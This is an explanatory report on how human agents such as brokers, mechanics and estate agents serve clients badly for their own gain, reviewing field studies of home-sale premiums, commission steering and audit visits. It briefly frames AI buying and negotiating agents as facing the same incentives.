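# When Human Agents Betray Their Clients, and What This Predicts for AI Agents That Buy and Negotiate

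## What does it mean for an agent to betray a client, and how can researchers tell?

People often hire others to do things they lack the time or knowledge to do themselves, such as selling a house, investing savings or repairing a car. Economists call the person who hires the *principal* and the person hired the *agent*. The agent usually knows more than the principal, and some agents earn more when the principal does worse. An AI system that shops or negotiates for its user can be in the same position, though most of the field evidence so far concerns people.

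Merlin and Elaine Toffel, an electrician and an accountant from Illinois, saved for four decades in Vanguard funds. When Merlin developed Alzheimer's disease, Elaine asked a broker at a local bank for help. The broker persuaded her to sell the funds and buy $650,000 of variable annuities, insurance products that combine an investment fund with a guarantee of income. InvestmentNews' *Perez calls out variable annuities in argument for DOL fiduciary rule* (2015) reports that the annuities charged 4% a year, or $26,000 on that sum, and 7% for withdrawing the money. Thomas Perez, then the US labor secretary, said the advice cost the couple more than $50,000. Obama (2015), in *Remarks at AARP Headquarters*, said they had been clients of the institution for years and trusted it, and suddenly found themselves short of cash.

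Elaine Toffel could read a fee schedule, but she could not tell from an account statement whether guaranteed income was worth 4% a year. That depends on how long the buyer lives, what the markets do and what else the buyer could have bought. Outsiders have trouble judging the case too. Perez told the story to win support for a new rule on advisers, and the head of an annuity trade body replied that she did not know the details of the sale. Perez did not allege malice; he spoke of "good people operating in a structurally flawed system". The broker may have picked the annuity for the pay it brought, or may have thought it a sound way to protect a sick man's wife, but her loss is the same either way.

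### Terms

In this report, the principal is a *client* when the agent is human and a *user* when the agent is an AI system. The *counterparty* is the other party to the deal. The agent's *information advantage* is what the agent knows about value, quality or need that the principal does not.

A *commission* is pay that depends on a sale going through, usually a percentage of the price and often paid by the seller. A house seller and the seller's agent both gain from a higher price, but the agent gains much less. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, start from a typical American commission of 6%. Half goes to the buyer's agent and about half of the rest to the agent's firm, which leaves the seller's agent about 1.5% of each extra dollar. If another week of marketing costs that agent $200 in money and time, the agent comes out ahead only if the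 price rises by more than $13,333. The owner would wait the extra week for a much smaller increase. One argument for commissions, made at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, was that they spare investors a large upfront fee to their broker.

The information advantage matters most for what economists call *credence goods*, where the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the service was necessary or whether the seller did it properly. For example, if a mechanic replaces the engine of a car that needed only a small adjustment, the car runs just as well, so the owner cannot tell that the new engine was unnecessary. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts these with goods that buyers can judge sooner or later. Buyers already know what petrol is, can inspect clothes before purchase, and can judge wine by drinking it.

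A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to put the client's interest before one's own. In 2015, American brokers mostly had to meet a weaker standard, which required only that a product be suitable. The Center for Retirement Research's *Conflicted Financial Advice Hurts IRA Investors* (2015) illustrates the difference with two funds that track the same index and earn the same return before expenses. One pays the adviser a kickback, which leaves the investor with less. If this more expensive fund passes the suitability test, the adviser may sell it and keep the kickback. If one seller offers both funds, the more expensive one is a *dominated product*, meaning that the same seller has something better for every buyer.

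### Four kinds of bad service

Here, *betrayal* means acting against the client's interest for the agent's own gain. Bad service takes at least four forms, which call for different remedies.

*Low effort* is the plainest form of betrayal. The agent holds fewer open houses or skims the file, because the agent does the work and the client gets most of the benefit. *Steering* means directing the client towards options that pay the agent more, or away from those that pay less. Levitt and Syverson's example is a travel agent who gets the client a flight they need but mentions only the airlines with the highest commission rates.

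*Selling what is not needed* goes further, and its form depends on what the client can check. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a garage whose customer cannot see the work but pays only if the car runs. A dishonest owner will do a small repair and bill for a large one (*overcharging*), because doing the large one would add unnecessary costs. If the customer can ask for the replaced part, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do. It will instead replace the part needlessly (*overtreatment*) if the more expensive job earns more. There is also *undertreatment*, which is selling a cheap fix to someone who needed the expensive one.

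*Honest error* is bad service given in good faith. It is not betrayal, but it is hard to tell apart from it. In 1992 California's consumer affairs department alleged, after an 18-month investigation, that the auto centers of the retailer Sears had charged its undercover agents an average of $223 for unnecessary repairs. Sears denied the allegations, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported its admission that its incentives had created an environment in which mistakes happened. The newspaper also reported that the company later settled, still denying wrongdoing. The word "mistakes" is ambiguous here. A mechanic with a sales quota may lie about a worn shock absorber, or may have come to sincerely believe that parts are worn because replacing them pays. The sincere mechanic would still give different advice if paid differently. Studies that test whether pay changes advice will therefore count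 both mechanics as responding to incentives, but researchers can separate them by studying what agents believe.

### Why a sensible client may follow slanted advice

A client who knows about the commission can still have reason to listen to the adviser, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an adviser knows the facts and a client makes the decision. The adviser sends a message that costs nothing to send and that the client cannot verify. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the adviser in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

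*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) uses the standard example. The state of the world, *t*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The client picks an action *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)², so the client's best action is *t*. The adviser loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so the adviser wants the client to pick a higher action, *t* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. Both know *b*.

For example, a car might need any amount of work from nothing to $1,500, with every amount equally likely, and the mechanic would like the owner to spend $75 more than the right sum, so *b* is 1/20. The owner can't trust exact estimates. If the owner believed them, a mechanic who thought $400 was right would say $475. The owner would learn to subtract $75, the mechanic would then say $550, and so on. Vague statements can be trustworthy, because any lie would have to be large. Suppose the mechanic says only "minor", "middling"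 or "major", and the owner responds by spending $100, $450 or $1,100. A mechanic who finds a $150 fault would like the owner to spend $225. Saying "minor" gets $125 less than that and "middling" gets $225 more, so the mechanic truthfully says "minor".

The cut-offs between the ranges follow from the same reasoning. On hearing a range, the owner does best to choose its midpoint. At a cut-off the mechanic must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the mechanic's favourite action there, the cut-off plus *b*, has to lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints. That works only if each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* ranges, the first of length *L*, the lengths must add up to 1:

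*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *L* must be positive, the maximum number of messages is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. For *b* = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the maximum is three. The ranges have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cut-offs at 2/15 and 7/15, or $200 and $700 in the garage example. The top range is the widest, so a mechanic who wants high spending is least informative when reporting that the car needs a lot of work.

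*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the client's average loss as 1/(12*N*²) + (*N*² − 1)*b*²/3, where *N* is the number of messages and *b* is the adviser's bias. The loss is about 0.016 with three messages, compared with 0.083 with no advice. In the garage example, the typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) falls from $433 to $189. The owner knows how biased the mechanic is and still does better by listening. The mechanic would also be better off if more information got through, but cannot make that happen by promising to be honest.

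Oddly, an owner in this example who paid whatever the mechanic asked would overspend by $75 each time but still end up closer to the right amount than the suspicious owner does, because discounting the advice makes it vague. Following the advice works better only while the bias is small and fixed. Even then, an owner who has heard a precise figure and knows about the $75 has every reason to subtract it.

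As the bias grows, the adviser can credibly send fewer distinct messages. Four are possible only if the bias is below 1/24, three only if it is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, which in the garage example means a slant of at least $375, the owner learns nothing from the advice and may as well guess. Sobel adds that an equilibrium in which the client ignores everything exists at every level of bias, and that talk conveys nothing when the adviser wants the same action whatever the facts. A salesman who gains equally from selling the annuity to anyone is in that position, unless conscience, reputation or the law gives him some stake in whether the client needs it.

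*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that senders in laboratory versions of the game reveal less as interests diverge, as predicted, but frequently reveal more than the theory allows. Advice in house sales is closer to the coarse messages the theory predicts. Levitt and Syverson argue that an estate agent can credibly tell the owner only to accept or refuse an offer. Any further enthusiasm carries no information, since the agent would express it about every offer the agent wanted accepted. An owner who knows less than the agent is best off following the recommendation, and will sometimes sell for too little as a result.

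### Four ways to detect betrayal

Asking clients whether they got good service is therefore a poor test. Buyers of credence goods cannot tell whether the service was good, and a client may lose out even after following good advice. Researchers have mainly used four study designs instead.

An *own-account comparison* compares what agents do for themselves with what they do for clients. Agents have the same knowledge in both cases, so a gap is hard to blame on ignorance. If they make the same poor choices with their own money, as some financial advisers do in their own portfolios, honest error is the more likely explanation. But agents' own affairs may differ from their clients' in other ways. Levitt and Syverson, who study the premium that estate agents get on their own homes, consider three: the agents' houses may be better in ways the data don't capture, the agents may work harder on their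 own sales, or they may be more patient than other owners. Time on the market helps test the first two. If agents merely worked less hard for clients, clients' homes should sell more slowly than the agents' own, but if agents talk clients into low offers, clients' homes should sell faster. Differences in patience would produce the same pattern as bad advice, so to rule them out, researchers have to ask how much more patient agents would need to be to explain the premium.

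In an *audit study*, trained people pose as clients with scripted needs and record how agents serve them. This is the most direct answer to the credence problem, because the researcher knows beforehand what the car or the patient needs. California regulators used a similar method in their undercover visits to Sears. An audit can show how often agents recommend unnecessary work, but it cannot show why on its own, since an incompetent mechanic and a greedy one may write the same estimate. Errors that heavily favor the agent suggest greed, but a mechanic who is afraid of a brake failure also replaces too much. Agents may also treat regular customers better than testers, who are strangers visiting once.

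The third design looks at a change or difference in what the agent earns. If advice changes when pay does, while clients' needs stay the same, pay is affecting the advice. At Sears, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears Offered Prizes, Trips*, the state blamed the repairs on a switch within the previous three years from higher hourly wages to commissions and strict sales quotas. Testing that explanation would call for identical visits made before the switch, or to garages that had kept the old wages. Comparisons between agents on different pay are open to selection bias. Levitt and Syverson make this objection to a study of the estate agency RE/MAX, whose agents pay a fixed fee and keep their whole commission, because such terms probably attract the most productive agents, who would get different results on any contract. A change imposed from outside, such as a new law or fee schedule,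 is better evidence, provided that nothing else changed with it. Even then, a response to pay does not prove harm. If surgeons operate more when the fee rises, the extra operations may be needless, or the old fee may have left some patients without operations they needed.

Lastly, researchers compare *informed with uninformed clients*. Agents who exploit an information advantage should do so less when the client is well informed, so one test is whether physicians get better care than other patients. But physicians differ from other patients in health, income and taste for treatment, and they may know which colleagues to avoid. They can also catch a colleague's honest mistakes, so better care may reflect fewer errors rather than less betrayal. An audit avoids the problem of differences between clients by sending the same car to the garage with two scripts. In one, the driver seems to know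 what is wrong with the car.

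## Do estate agents get more for their own homes than for their clients'?

The seller's agent in the earlier example, who keeps 1.5% of the price and has costs of $200 a week, gains from waiting another week only if the price rises by more than $13,333. Suppose the owner of a $300,000 house could get $10,000 more by waiting a week. The owner would gain $9,400 after the 6% commission, but the agent would gain $150 and spend $200, so the agent has a reason to call today's offer a good one. Levitt and Syverson compare the contract with sharecropping, where the tenant typically keeps half the crop and some economists think even that share gives the tenant poor incentives. An estate agent who kept half the sale price would gain from waiting another week for any increase above $400.

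Agents who sell their own homes keep nearly all of each extra dollar, so their sales can be compared with the sales they handle for clients. If agents persuade clients to accept low offers, the agents' own homes should sell for more and take longer to sell. The comparison assumes that agents know what is good for themselves, which is easier to believe about local house prices than about investments.

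### The Chicago result

Levitt and Syverson studied 98,038 sales of single-family homes in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, using the database in which local agents list homes for sale. The database records whether the listing agent had a stake in the house, which was true of 3,330 sales. They excluded houses that sold twice within three years, because agents who renovate houses for resale could have distorted the comparison.

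Agents' homes sold for $48,445 more on average than other homes on the same block, but they were also larger and newer and had more fireplaces. Levitt and Syverson therefore used regressions to estimate the premium on an agent's home while holding its recorded features constant. When they controlled for the suburb, the year and the size of the house, agents' homes sold for 4.8% more and took 17 days longer to sell. They then added the house's age, style and fittings, a list of words from its advertisement, and finally its block, which reduced the premium to 3.7% and the extra time to 9.5 days. On the median house, which sold for $208,000, a 3.7% premium is about $7,700.

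If agents exploit what clients don't know, the premium should be larger where clients know less. An owner on a street of identical houses can learn a lot from what the neighbours' houses sold for. Levitt and Syverson sorted blocks by how much their houses varied in style, and found a premium of 4.3% on the most varied third, 3.9% on the middle third and 2.3% on the most uniform third. On the most uniform blocks, agents' homes took no longer to sell than anyone else's. The premium also fell as the internet gave owners access to sale prices, from 4.9% in 1992–1995 to 3.2% in 1996–1999 and 2.9% in 2000–2002. Over the same period, the extra time agents' homes spent on the market shrank from more than two weeks to two and a half days.

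Levitt and Syverson also looked at whether the buyer had an agent. Buyers without one are probably easier to overcharge, and agents got 1.9% more from them when selling their own homes, but nothing extra when selling for clients. Levitt and Syverson suggest that clients miss out because a seller's agent who doesn't have to share the commission earns twice as much from the sale, and so will not risk losing it by bargaining hard.

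### Hidden quality, low effort and patience

Even if agents never gave clients bad advice, they could sell their own homes for more because their houses are nicer in ways the database doesn't record, because they work harder on their own sales, or because they are more patient than other owners.

Levitt and Syverson reject patience as the explanation because the reward for waiting is too large. Someone who gains 3.7% by waiting 9.5 days earns a return of 140% a year. They put the interest on a $200,000 home at $1,000 to $1,500 a month, so waiting 9.5 days costs an owner less than $500 and brings in $7,700. Even a very impatient owner, who discounts the future at 20% a year, would value the agent's outcome 3.2% more than the client's.

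Levitt and Syverson reject two other explanations for the higher prices: that agents' homes are better in ways the data don't record, and that agents work less hard for clients. They argue that a nicer house, or one whose agent worked harder, should sell sooner, yet agents' homes sold later. This is convincing for effort but less so for quality, because their regressions show that better houses often sell more slowly. Homes with six or more bedrooms took about a month longer to sell than homes with two, other things equal, and homes up to five years old took about 40 days longer than older ones. Grand houses presumably have fewer possible buyers. If unrecorded features such as granite worktops have the same effect as extra bedrooms, they would raise both the price and the time to sale, which is what Levitt and Syverson found for agents' homes.

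The comparison between blocks has a similar weakness. Houses on blocks with more varied styles probably also differ more in ways that nobody recorded, so hidden quality would produce a larger premium there too. There is less reason to expect hidden quality to matter more when the buyer has no agent.

Levitt and Syverson did two further checks. First, they assumed that unrecorded differences between houses resemble the recorded ones and extrapolated, which gave a premium of 3.4% and 5.7 extra days on the market. Second, they compared each agent's own home with the homes the same agent sold for clients. This removes differences in skill between agents, and it lowered their original estimates to a premium of 2.9% and a delay of 6.5 days.

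### Texas and Virginia

*Conflicts between principals and agents* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavaş, 2005) made the same comparison using Texas sales from 1998 to 2002. Agents' own homes sold for about 4.5% more than clients' homes, but took about as long to sell.

Bian, Turnbull and Waller (2017), in *Client Externality Effects Of Agents Selling Their Own Properties*, studied how clients fare when their agent is also selling the agent's own home. In their model, an agent divides effort so that the last hour spent on each listing brings in the same return. The agent's own home is like a listing with a very large commission, so the model predicts that an agent who is selling one works more hours in total but fewer for clients.

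The data came from central Virginia between 1999 and 2009 and included 1,215 client homes whose agent was also selling a house of their own. These homes took 30 to 46% longer to sell than other clients' homes and sold for 1.8% less. Bian and colleagues' preferred model, which estimates price and time together, gives a smaller loss of 1.3%, or about $1,800, but a time to sale that is over 55% longer. Both effects were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but neither was significant in the years after the market peaked in 2006.

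Unlike the Chicago design, this one compares clients with clients, so it doesn't matter whether agents live in nicer houses. But the clients have different agents. Agents selling their own house were much busier, averaging 245 listings over the period against 107 for the whole sample, and 35% of the client homes in question were new, against 18% overall. Some of these agents may have been selling whole developments for builders. The regressions control for the number of listings and for new construction, but perhaps not for everything associated with them. If the result holds, it points to low effort, the explanation that Levitt and Syverson had rejected for Chicago.

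### What the listings described

The main challenge to all these premiums is *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018). They argue that agents' own homes sold for more because they were nicer, in ways that buyers could see but earlier researchers' models left out.

Two of the Phoenix sales illustrate the problem. Both houses had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and just under 1,500 square feet, and they sold within two weeks of each other in the same neighbourhood in March 2013. One sold for $167,000 and the other for $139,900. A model that uses only size, age and location overestimates the price of the cheaper house by about 15% and underestimates the other by about 13%. But the listing for the more expensive house mentions remodelled baths, new kitchen cabinets and new plumbing, while the other listing says the house "needs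 cosmetic work". When the model also uses the words of the listings, the errors shrink to less than 1% and about 5%.

Such gaps bias the estimated premium only if the missing features are more or less common in agents' homes than in clients'. Suppose a remodelled bathroom adds 10% to the price, and remodelled bathrooms are 20 percentage points more common in agents' homes than in otherwise similar client homes. A model that leaves out this feature will overstate the agents' premium by 10% × 0.2, or 2%, even if agents serve every client perfectly. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Leaving out a feature that is equally common in both groups would make the model less accurate but would not bias the premium.

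Levitt and Syverson knew of the danger, so they included 61 words and phrases from the advertisements, such as "amazing" and "beautiful". Liu and colleagues instead used LASSO to choose from the 2,000 most common words in the listings. LASSO is a regression with a penalty for each word included, so that only useful words stay in. A word with a modest effect on price can still bias the premium if it is much more common in agents' listings, so they ran the selection twice, once to predict prices and once to predict whether the agent owned the house, and kept every word selected in either run. This gave 1,057 words for Atlanta and 1,167 for Phoenix.

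Before controlling for the words, agents' homes sold for 4.0% more in Phoenix and 3.3% more in Atlanta, similar to the premiums in earlier studies. Controlling for the words reduced the premium to 1.7% in Phoenix and 1.2% in Atlanta, where it was no longer statistically significant. Using the shorter Chicago list instead reduced it much less, to 3.1% in Phoenix and 2.1% in Atlanta.

Adding over a thousand variables might shrink the premium by chance. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving each house the description of another, and the premium returned to almost exactly its original size. They also compared sales of the same house at different dates, a common way to control for differences in quality that the data don't show. This doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may buy a run-down house and renovate it before selling. In these same-house comparisons too, adding the words from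 the descriptions cut the Phoenix premium, from 2.9% to 1.3%.

In the journal version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2020) again report that the premiums "dissipate" once the text is included. The working paper, the source of the figures above, goes further and concludes that "an agency problem does not exist", but its own estimates don't support that. The Phoenix estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way, so a premium of zero is very unlikely. A premium of 1.1% remained even when Liu and colleagues kept only neighbourhoods where agents had sold their own homes, and only agents who had done so. The Atlanta estimate is imprecise because agents owned only about 2% of the homes there, and it is compatible with both no premium and a premium of 3.5%.

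Controlling for the words in a listing may also remove some of what the research is trying to measure. "New" appeared more often in agents' listings of their own homes, and Liu and colleagues infer that agents tend to make modest upgrades before selling. Knowing which upgrades pay off is part of an agent's expertise. If agents fit new carpets in their own homes but don't suggest it to clients, the clients lose money because of the agents' low effort, and that loss won't show up in a model that compares only houses with new carpets. Agents might also write fuller descriptions of their own homes. Liu and colleagues reply that the important words describe features that buyers can check against the photographs. That makes it hard to invent features, but an agent can still forget to mention a client's granite. On the other hand, even a thousand words leave out some of what a buyer sees, so differences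 in quality could still explain part of the remaining 1.7%.

The Phoenix figures also go against the idea that the internet closed the gap. With the words included, the premium on occupied homes rose from 1.0% in 2000–2003 to 2.7% in 2010–2013, even though owners by then could look up far more information than the Chicago sellers of the 1990s could.

### Did agents really wait longer?

The words do not explain why agents' homes took longer to sell in Chicago, because even before controlling for the words, agents' homes in Phoenix and Atlanta took only about two days longer, and the difference was not statistically significant in either city. The exception was the Phoenix housing bust, when the delay was about 10 days without the words and 11 with them, though the evidence for it is weak. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

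| Place and period | Premium on agents' own homes | Time to sale compared with clients' homes |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago suburbs, 1992–2002 | 3.7% | 9.5 days longer |
| Texas, 1998–2002 | 4.5% | About the same |
| Central Virginia, 1999–2009 | 2.4% | Shorter |
| Phoenix, 2000–2013 | 4.0%, or 1.7% with the listing words | No clear difference |
| Atlanta, 2007–2016 | 3.3%, or 1.2% (not significant) with the listing words | No clear difference |

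The delay therefore looks like a feature of Chicago in the 1990s, and it had almost gone even there by 2000. The argument that agents give clients bad advice rested on that delay. Where agents' homes sell just as fast as clients' homes, holding out for better offers cannot explain why agents get higher prices, but working less hard for clients can. Agents might also work harder to find buyers for their own homes and then turn down the low offers, with little net effect on the time to sale. Either way the client loses and the agent saves trouble. A client who gets bad advice could hire an appraiser, but that would not help if the problem is that the agent holds too few open houses.

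### Do sellers gain from using an agent at all?

An agent who gets less for clients' homes than for their own may still be worth hiring. To find out, researchers have to compare owners who use an agent with owners who don't. This is difficult in most of America because, for a long time, owners could list their homes in the main database only by hiring an agent. Buyers' agents may also steer their clients away from homes that owners are selling themselves.

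In *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, Bernheim and Meer (2008) found an exception on Stanford University's campus. Only faculty and some senior staff may own homes there, and the housing office lists every home for free, whether or not the seller uses an agent. They counted 755 usable sales between 1980 and early 2008. Agents handled 133 of these and charged the usual commission of 5 to 6%.

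Homes sold through agents went for 43% more on average, but they were larger and better. After adjusting for recorded features, the difference was almost exactly zero. When Bernheim and Meer compared sales of the same home at different times, using an agent lowered the price by 5.9%. The loss rose to between 7.5% and 7.7% when they also allowed prices of better homes to move differently from the rest. Together with the commission, this came to nearly $100,000 on the average home. Owners who used agents also seem to have set lower initial asking prices, and were more likely to sell within two months, though the evidence on speed is mixed.

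Hidden quality is less of a problem here than in Chicago. Agents tended to get the better homes, so whatever the model leaves out probably makes them look more useful than they were. Imprecision is a larger problem. The statistical range around the highest estimate runs from a loss of less than 1% to one of about 14%, and the upper part is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. An agent's expertise should raise the sale price, or at least not lower it, so an owner who hires one should lose, before commission, no more than the gap between what agents get for their own homes and what they get for their clients'. In Chicago, that gap was estimated at 3.7% even before anyone questioned the figure.

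Stanford may also be a poor guide to other places, because an agent has less to offer when the only possible buyers are the seller's colleagues. Bernheim and Meer point out, though, that local papers gave owners off campus much the same price information, and that many faculty members live off campus. They also report that Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné found no effect on price when comparing full-service agents in Madison, Wisconsin, with a website for owners selling alone. Those agents also provided access to the main database, which presumably helps, so the rest of their service may have been worth little. Stanford's housing office received an early draft of Bernheim and Meer's study in late 2006, and the draft circulated among homeowners. The share of sellers who used an agent fell from 59.5% that year to 28.6% the next.

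### How much of the famous result survives?

Agents still get a premium on their own homes, but it is probably about half the original estimate. In Phoenix, the premium was 3.1% after controlling for the Chicago word list and 1.7%, or 55% as much, after controlling for the longer list. The Chicago estimate of 3.7% already allows for the shorter list. If the longer one had the same effect there, the premium would be about 2%, or some $4,200 on the median house. This is a rough guess, since nobody has applied the longer list to the Chicago listings, and it doesn't separate the effect of bad advice from the effects of low effort and unrecorded quality. But the incentive that Levitt and Syverson described is strong enough to produce a gap of that size. An agent who got the client the extra $4,200 would earn only about $63 more, which would cover about two days' costs at $200 a week.

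## Do home buyers' agents avoid listings that pay them less?

The agents who did better selling their own homes than their clients' were working for sellers. Most American buyers have an agent too, and until August 2024 the seller usually decided what that agent earned. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the trade body whose affiliates run nearly all of the local listing databases, required each listing to state what the buyer's agent would receive. Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, compare this arrangement to a defendant offering the plaintiff's lawyer a bonus for settling the case.

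Agents could see the rate on every listing and filter their searches by it, but NAR's rules barred the databases from showing it to the public. The service looked free to buyers because they never got a bill. In a survey for the property website Redfin, more than half of recent buyers did not fully understand how their agent earned money.

On a $400,000 house, a 3% commission is $12,000 and a 2.5% commission is $10,000. The brokerage typically takes 40%, so a buyer's agent earns $1,200 more by steering a client to a house that pays 3% instead of one at the same price that pays 2.5%. Talking the client into overpaying by $10,000 for the 3% house would earn the agent only $180 more. The agent therefore has a much stronger financial reason to care about which house the client buys than about the price.

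### Why sellers paid the other side's agent

NAR's rule set no minimum, so a seller could have offered the buyer's agent $1. In most markets, over 99% of sellers offered 2% or more. *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2015) explains this with a simple model. Two owners are selling identical houses to one buyer, and the buyer's agent decides which house to show. The owners outbid each other on commission until selling is barely worthwhile. If the house will sell for *p* and the owner would accept no less than *v* after commission, the total commission rises to *p* − *v*, which the two agents in the sale split equally.

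Suppose *p* is $400,000 and *v* is $380,000. The buyer's agent gets $10,000, even if the work costs only $3,000 in time and expenses. Both owners now offer the same commission, so the agent has no reason to steer buyers toward either house. The threat of steering alone keeps commissions high. Finding little steering in the data would therefore not show that the arrangement is harmless. Researchers have to look at the few sellers who offer less than the others.

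### The same house at different rates

Barwick and colleagues studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Sellers offered the buyer's agent 2.5% in 59% of listings and 2% in 31%, and the researchers counted anything below 2.5% as low. Among homes listed in the same market and year, those with low commissions were 9 percentage points less likely to sell. The gap was also 9 points when the same home was listed at different rates. It fell to 5 points after they adjusted for the seller's patience and the quality of the listing agent and office. Since only 56% of these listings ended in a sale, 5 percentage points (given as "5%" in the abstract) is nearly a tenth of the usual chance. The low-commission homes that sold took 12% longer, or about eight days, and went for about the same price as others.

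Sellers' patience could also explain why homes with low commissions sell less readily. A patient owner might offer a low commission and also hold out for a high price, which would slow the sale even without steering. Barwick and colleagues measured patience by comparing the asking price with the price predicted from the home's features. Adjusting for it reduced the gap in the chance of a sale from 9 percentage points to 6, so patience seems to explain some of the gap. But when they compared listings by the same seller, using 31,407 listings from people who listed more than once, those with low commissions were still 7 percentage points less likely to sell.

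The seller's own agent might also be to blame. A seller who offers the buyer's agent 2% probably pays the listing agent 2% as well, and may get fewer open houses in return. To test this, Barwick and colleagues compared listings that had the same listing agent, year and property type, and listing commissions within $500 of each other. A listing agent earns $10,000 from either a $500,000 house at 2% or a $400,000 house at 2.5%, and so has equal reason to work on both. But a buyer's agent whose client can spend $500,000 would earn more from another house at that price that pays 2.5%. Within these groups, homes with low rates were still less likely to sell.

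In one check, they allowed for lasting differences between more than 9,000 listing agents, and the gap shrank to 3 points. They think adding so many variables made the estimate artificially small, but some of the original gap may come from weaker listing agents.

Other patterns fit steering better than they fit either alternative. Low-commission homes did worse where more nearby homes offered high commissions, which gave buyers' agents other homes to show. They also did worse when the listing office was new and independent, and so relied more on other firms' cooperation. Only 17% of new offices reached the top quarter of their market by revenue. Those that specialised in low commissions were 5 percentage points less likely to do so, even though charging less than rivals is a way to grow in most trades.

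### Page views and slow sales

The Massachusetts data cover one region and end in 2011, when property websites had about a tenth of the visitors they had a decade later. In November 2020, a proposed settlement between NAR and the US Justice Department allowed these websites to publish the buyer's agent's commission. Barry and colleagues used this change to study about 265,000 Redfin listings from 34 large markets, collected between June 2021 and February 2022. Gaps in the data left 33 markets for studying page views and 32 for studying sales.

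The data came from REX, a discount brokerage that had paid a contractor to collect them. Fried had worked there as a data scientist. REX had an interest in the result because it generally did not promise buyers' agents a commission and accused them of avoiding its listings. The data and code are public, so others can check the work.

If agents leave low-paying homes out of the lists they send to clients, fewer people should look those homes up. Barry and colleagues compared how many views each listing had after eight days on the site. They adjusted for location, size, age, brokerage and how the asking price compared with Redfin's estimate of the home's value. The usual commission was 3% in Austin but 2% in Boston, so they grouped listings by how far the commission fell below the local rate.

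| Commission offered to the buyer's agent | Page views | Time to sell | Odds of selling within 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the local rate | 4.1% fewer | 15.5% longer | 22% lower |
| Further below, but at least 2% | 4.1% fewer | 16.9% longer | 33% lower |
| Below 2% | 8.2% fewer | 32.7% longer | 51% lower |

In a typical market, homes in the bottom row were 75% more likely to remain unsold. Only about 1% of sellers offered so little, so the top row is a better guide to what an ordinary seller risks by offering slightly less. In Atlanta, for example, offering just below the local rate raised a typical home's chance of not selling from 11.6% to 16.8%.

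The differences in page views are small because most people who look at a listing did not get it from an agent. If agents' recommendations account for a quarter of all views, an 8.2% drop means agents held back about a third of the lowest-paying homes, or more than half if the share is 15%. Nobody knows the true share, so the page views are better evidence that steering happens than of how often it happens. Redfin later stopped publishing the counts and called them unreliable, but random errors would not make low-commission homes in particular look unpopular.

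Unlike the Massachusetts study, this one can't compare the same home or the same seller at different rates. Sellers who offer under 2% are unusual, and may also be slow to answer questions or difficult about viewings. Barry and colleagues reply that these sellers did not overprice their homes and, once they had a buyer, closed the sale as quickly as anyone else. They also repeated the analysis with only those listing agents who had at least one low-commission listing. Views for the lowest-paying homes were still 11% lower, so bad listing agents are unlikely to be the cause.

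The least convincing test concerns "iBuyers", companies that buy houses for cash and resell them. Many traditional agents saw these companies as a threat. iBuyers' homes had 12 to 15% fewer views on average than other homes, even after adjusting for the commission, and Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, took at least 50% longer to sell its homes in every market studied. But as Barry and colleagues acknowledge, people may sell to an iBuyer because their house is hard to sell, and buyers may look at these homes on the companies' own websites.

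Opendoor's pricing is more informative, because buyers' agents were its largest expense and it had a strong reason to pay them as little as it could. Mike DelPrete, a property analyst, tracked the commissions it offered them in Atlanta, where the usual rate was 3%. Opendoor tried 1.5%, gave that up, and was later offering 2 to 2.25%. Apparently it lost too many sales at 1.5% but didn't need to pay the full 3%.

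Bright MLS, a listing service whose area includes Washington and Philadelphia, published an analysis showing instead that homes offering higher commissions took longer to sell. The analysis fitted a single straight line through all commission rates. In Philadelphia, listings above the usual rate outnumber those below it by more than seven to one, so the line mostly reflects sellers who offered extra, perhaps because their homes were hard to sell. It is weak evidence about what happens to a seller who offers less than the usual rate.

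### What agents did when a client asked

Sales data cannot show what an agent was thinking. In 2021, reporters from the Canadian broadcaster CBC posed as buyers and asked three agents to find them a house. One house that met their criteria offered the buyer's agent a 1% commission, worth more than $14,000, instead of the usual 2.5%. The first agent called the house overpriced and said most agents would not show it, but agreed to show it to them. The second claimed to have called the owner but been unable to arrange a viewing because of the tenants' schedule. The owner had no tenants and said nobody had called. The third told the reporters that the house was $200,000 too expensive and that the owner would not negotiate. According to the owner, this agent had asked about the commission and then said she would keep her clients to herself.

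Three agents are too few to estimate a rate, but inventing a tenant is hard to explain as an honest mistake. REX says it recorded more than 700 calls in which agents refused to show its homes because of how it handled commissions. In one released call, the agent says, "I'll tell them that the property is sold." REX chose which calls to release and counted about a hundred hang-ups as refusals, so the recordings show that some agents avoid its homes over commissions, but not how many.

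### The industry's replies

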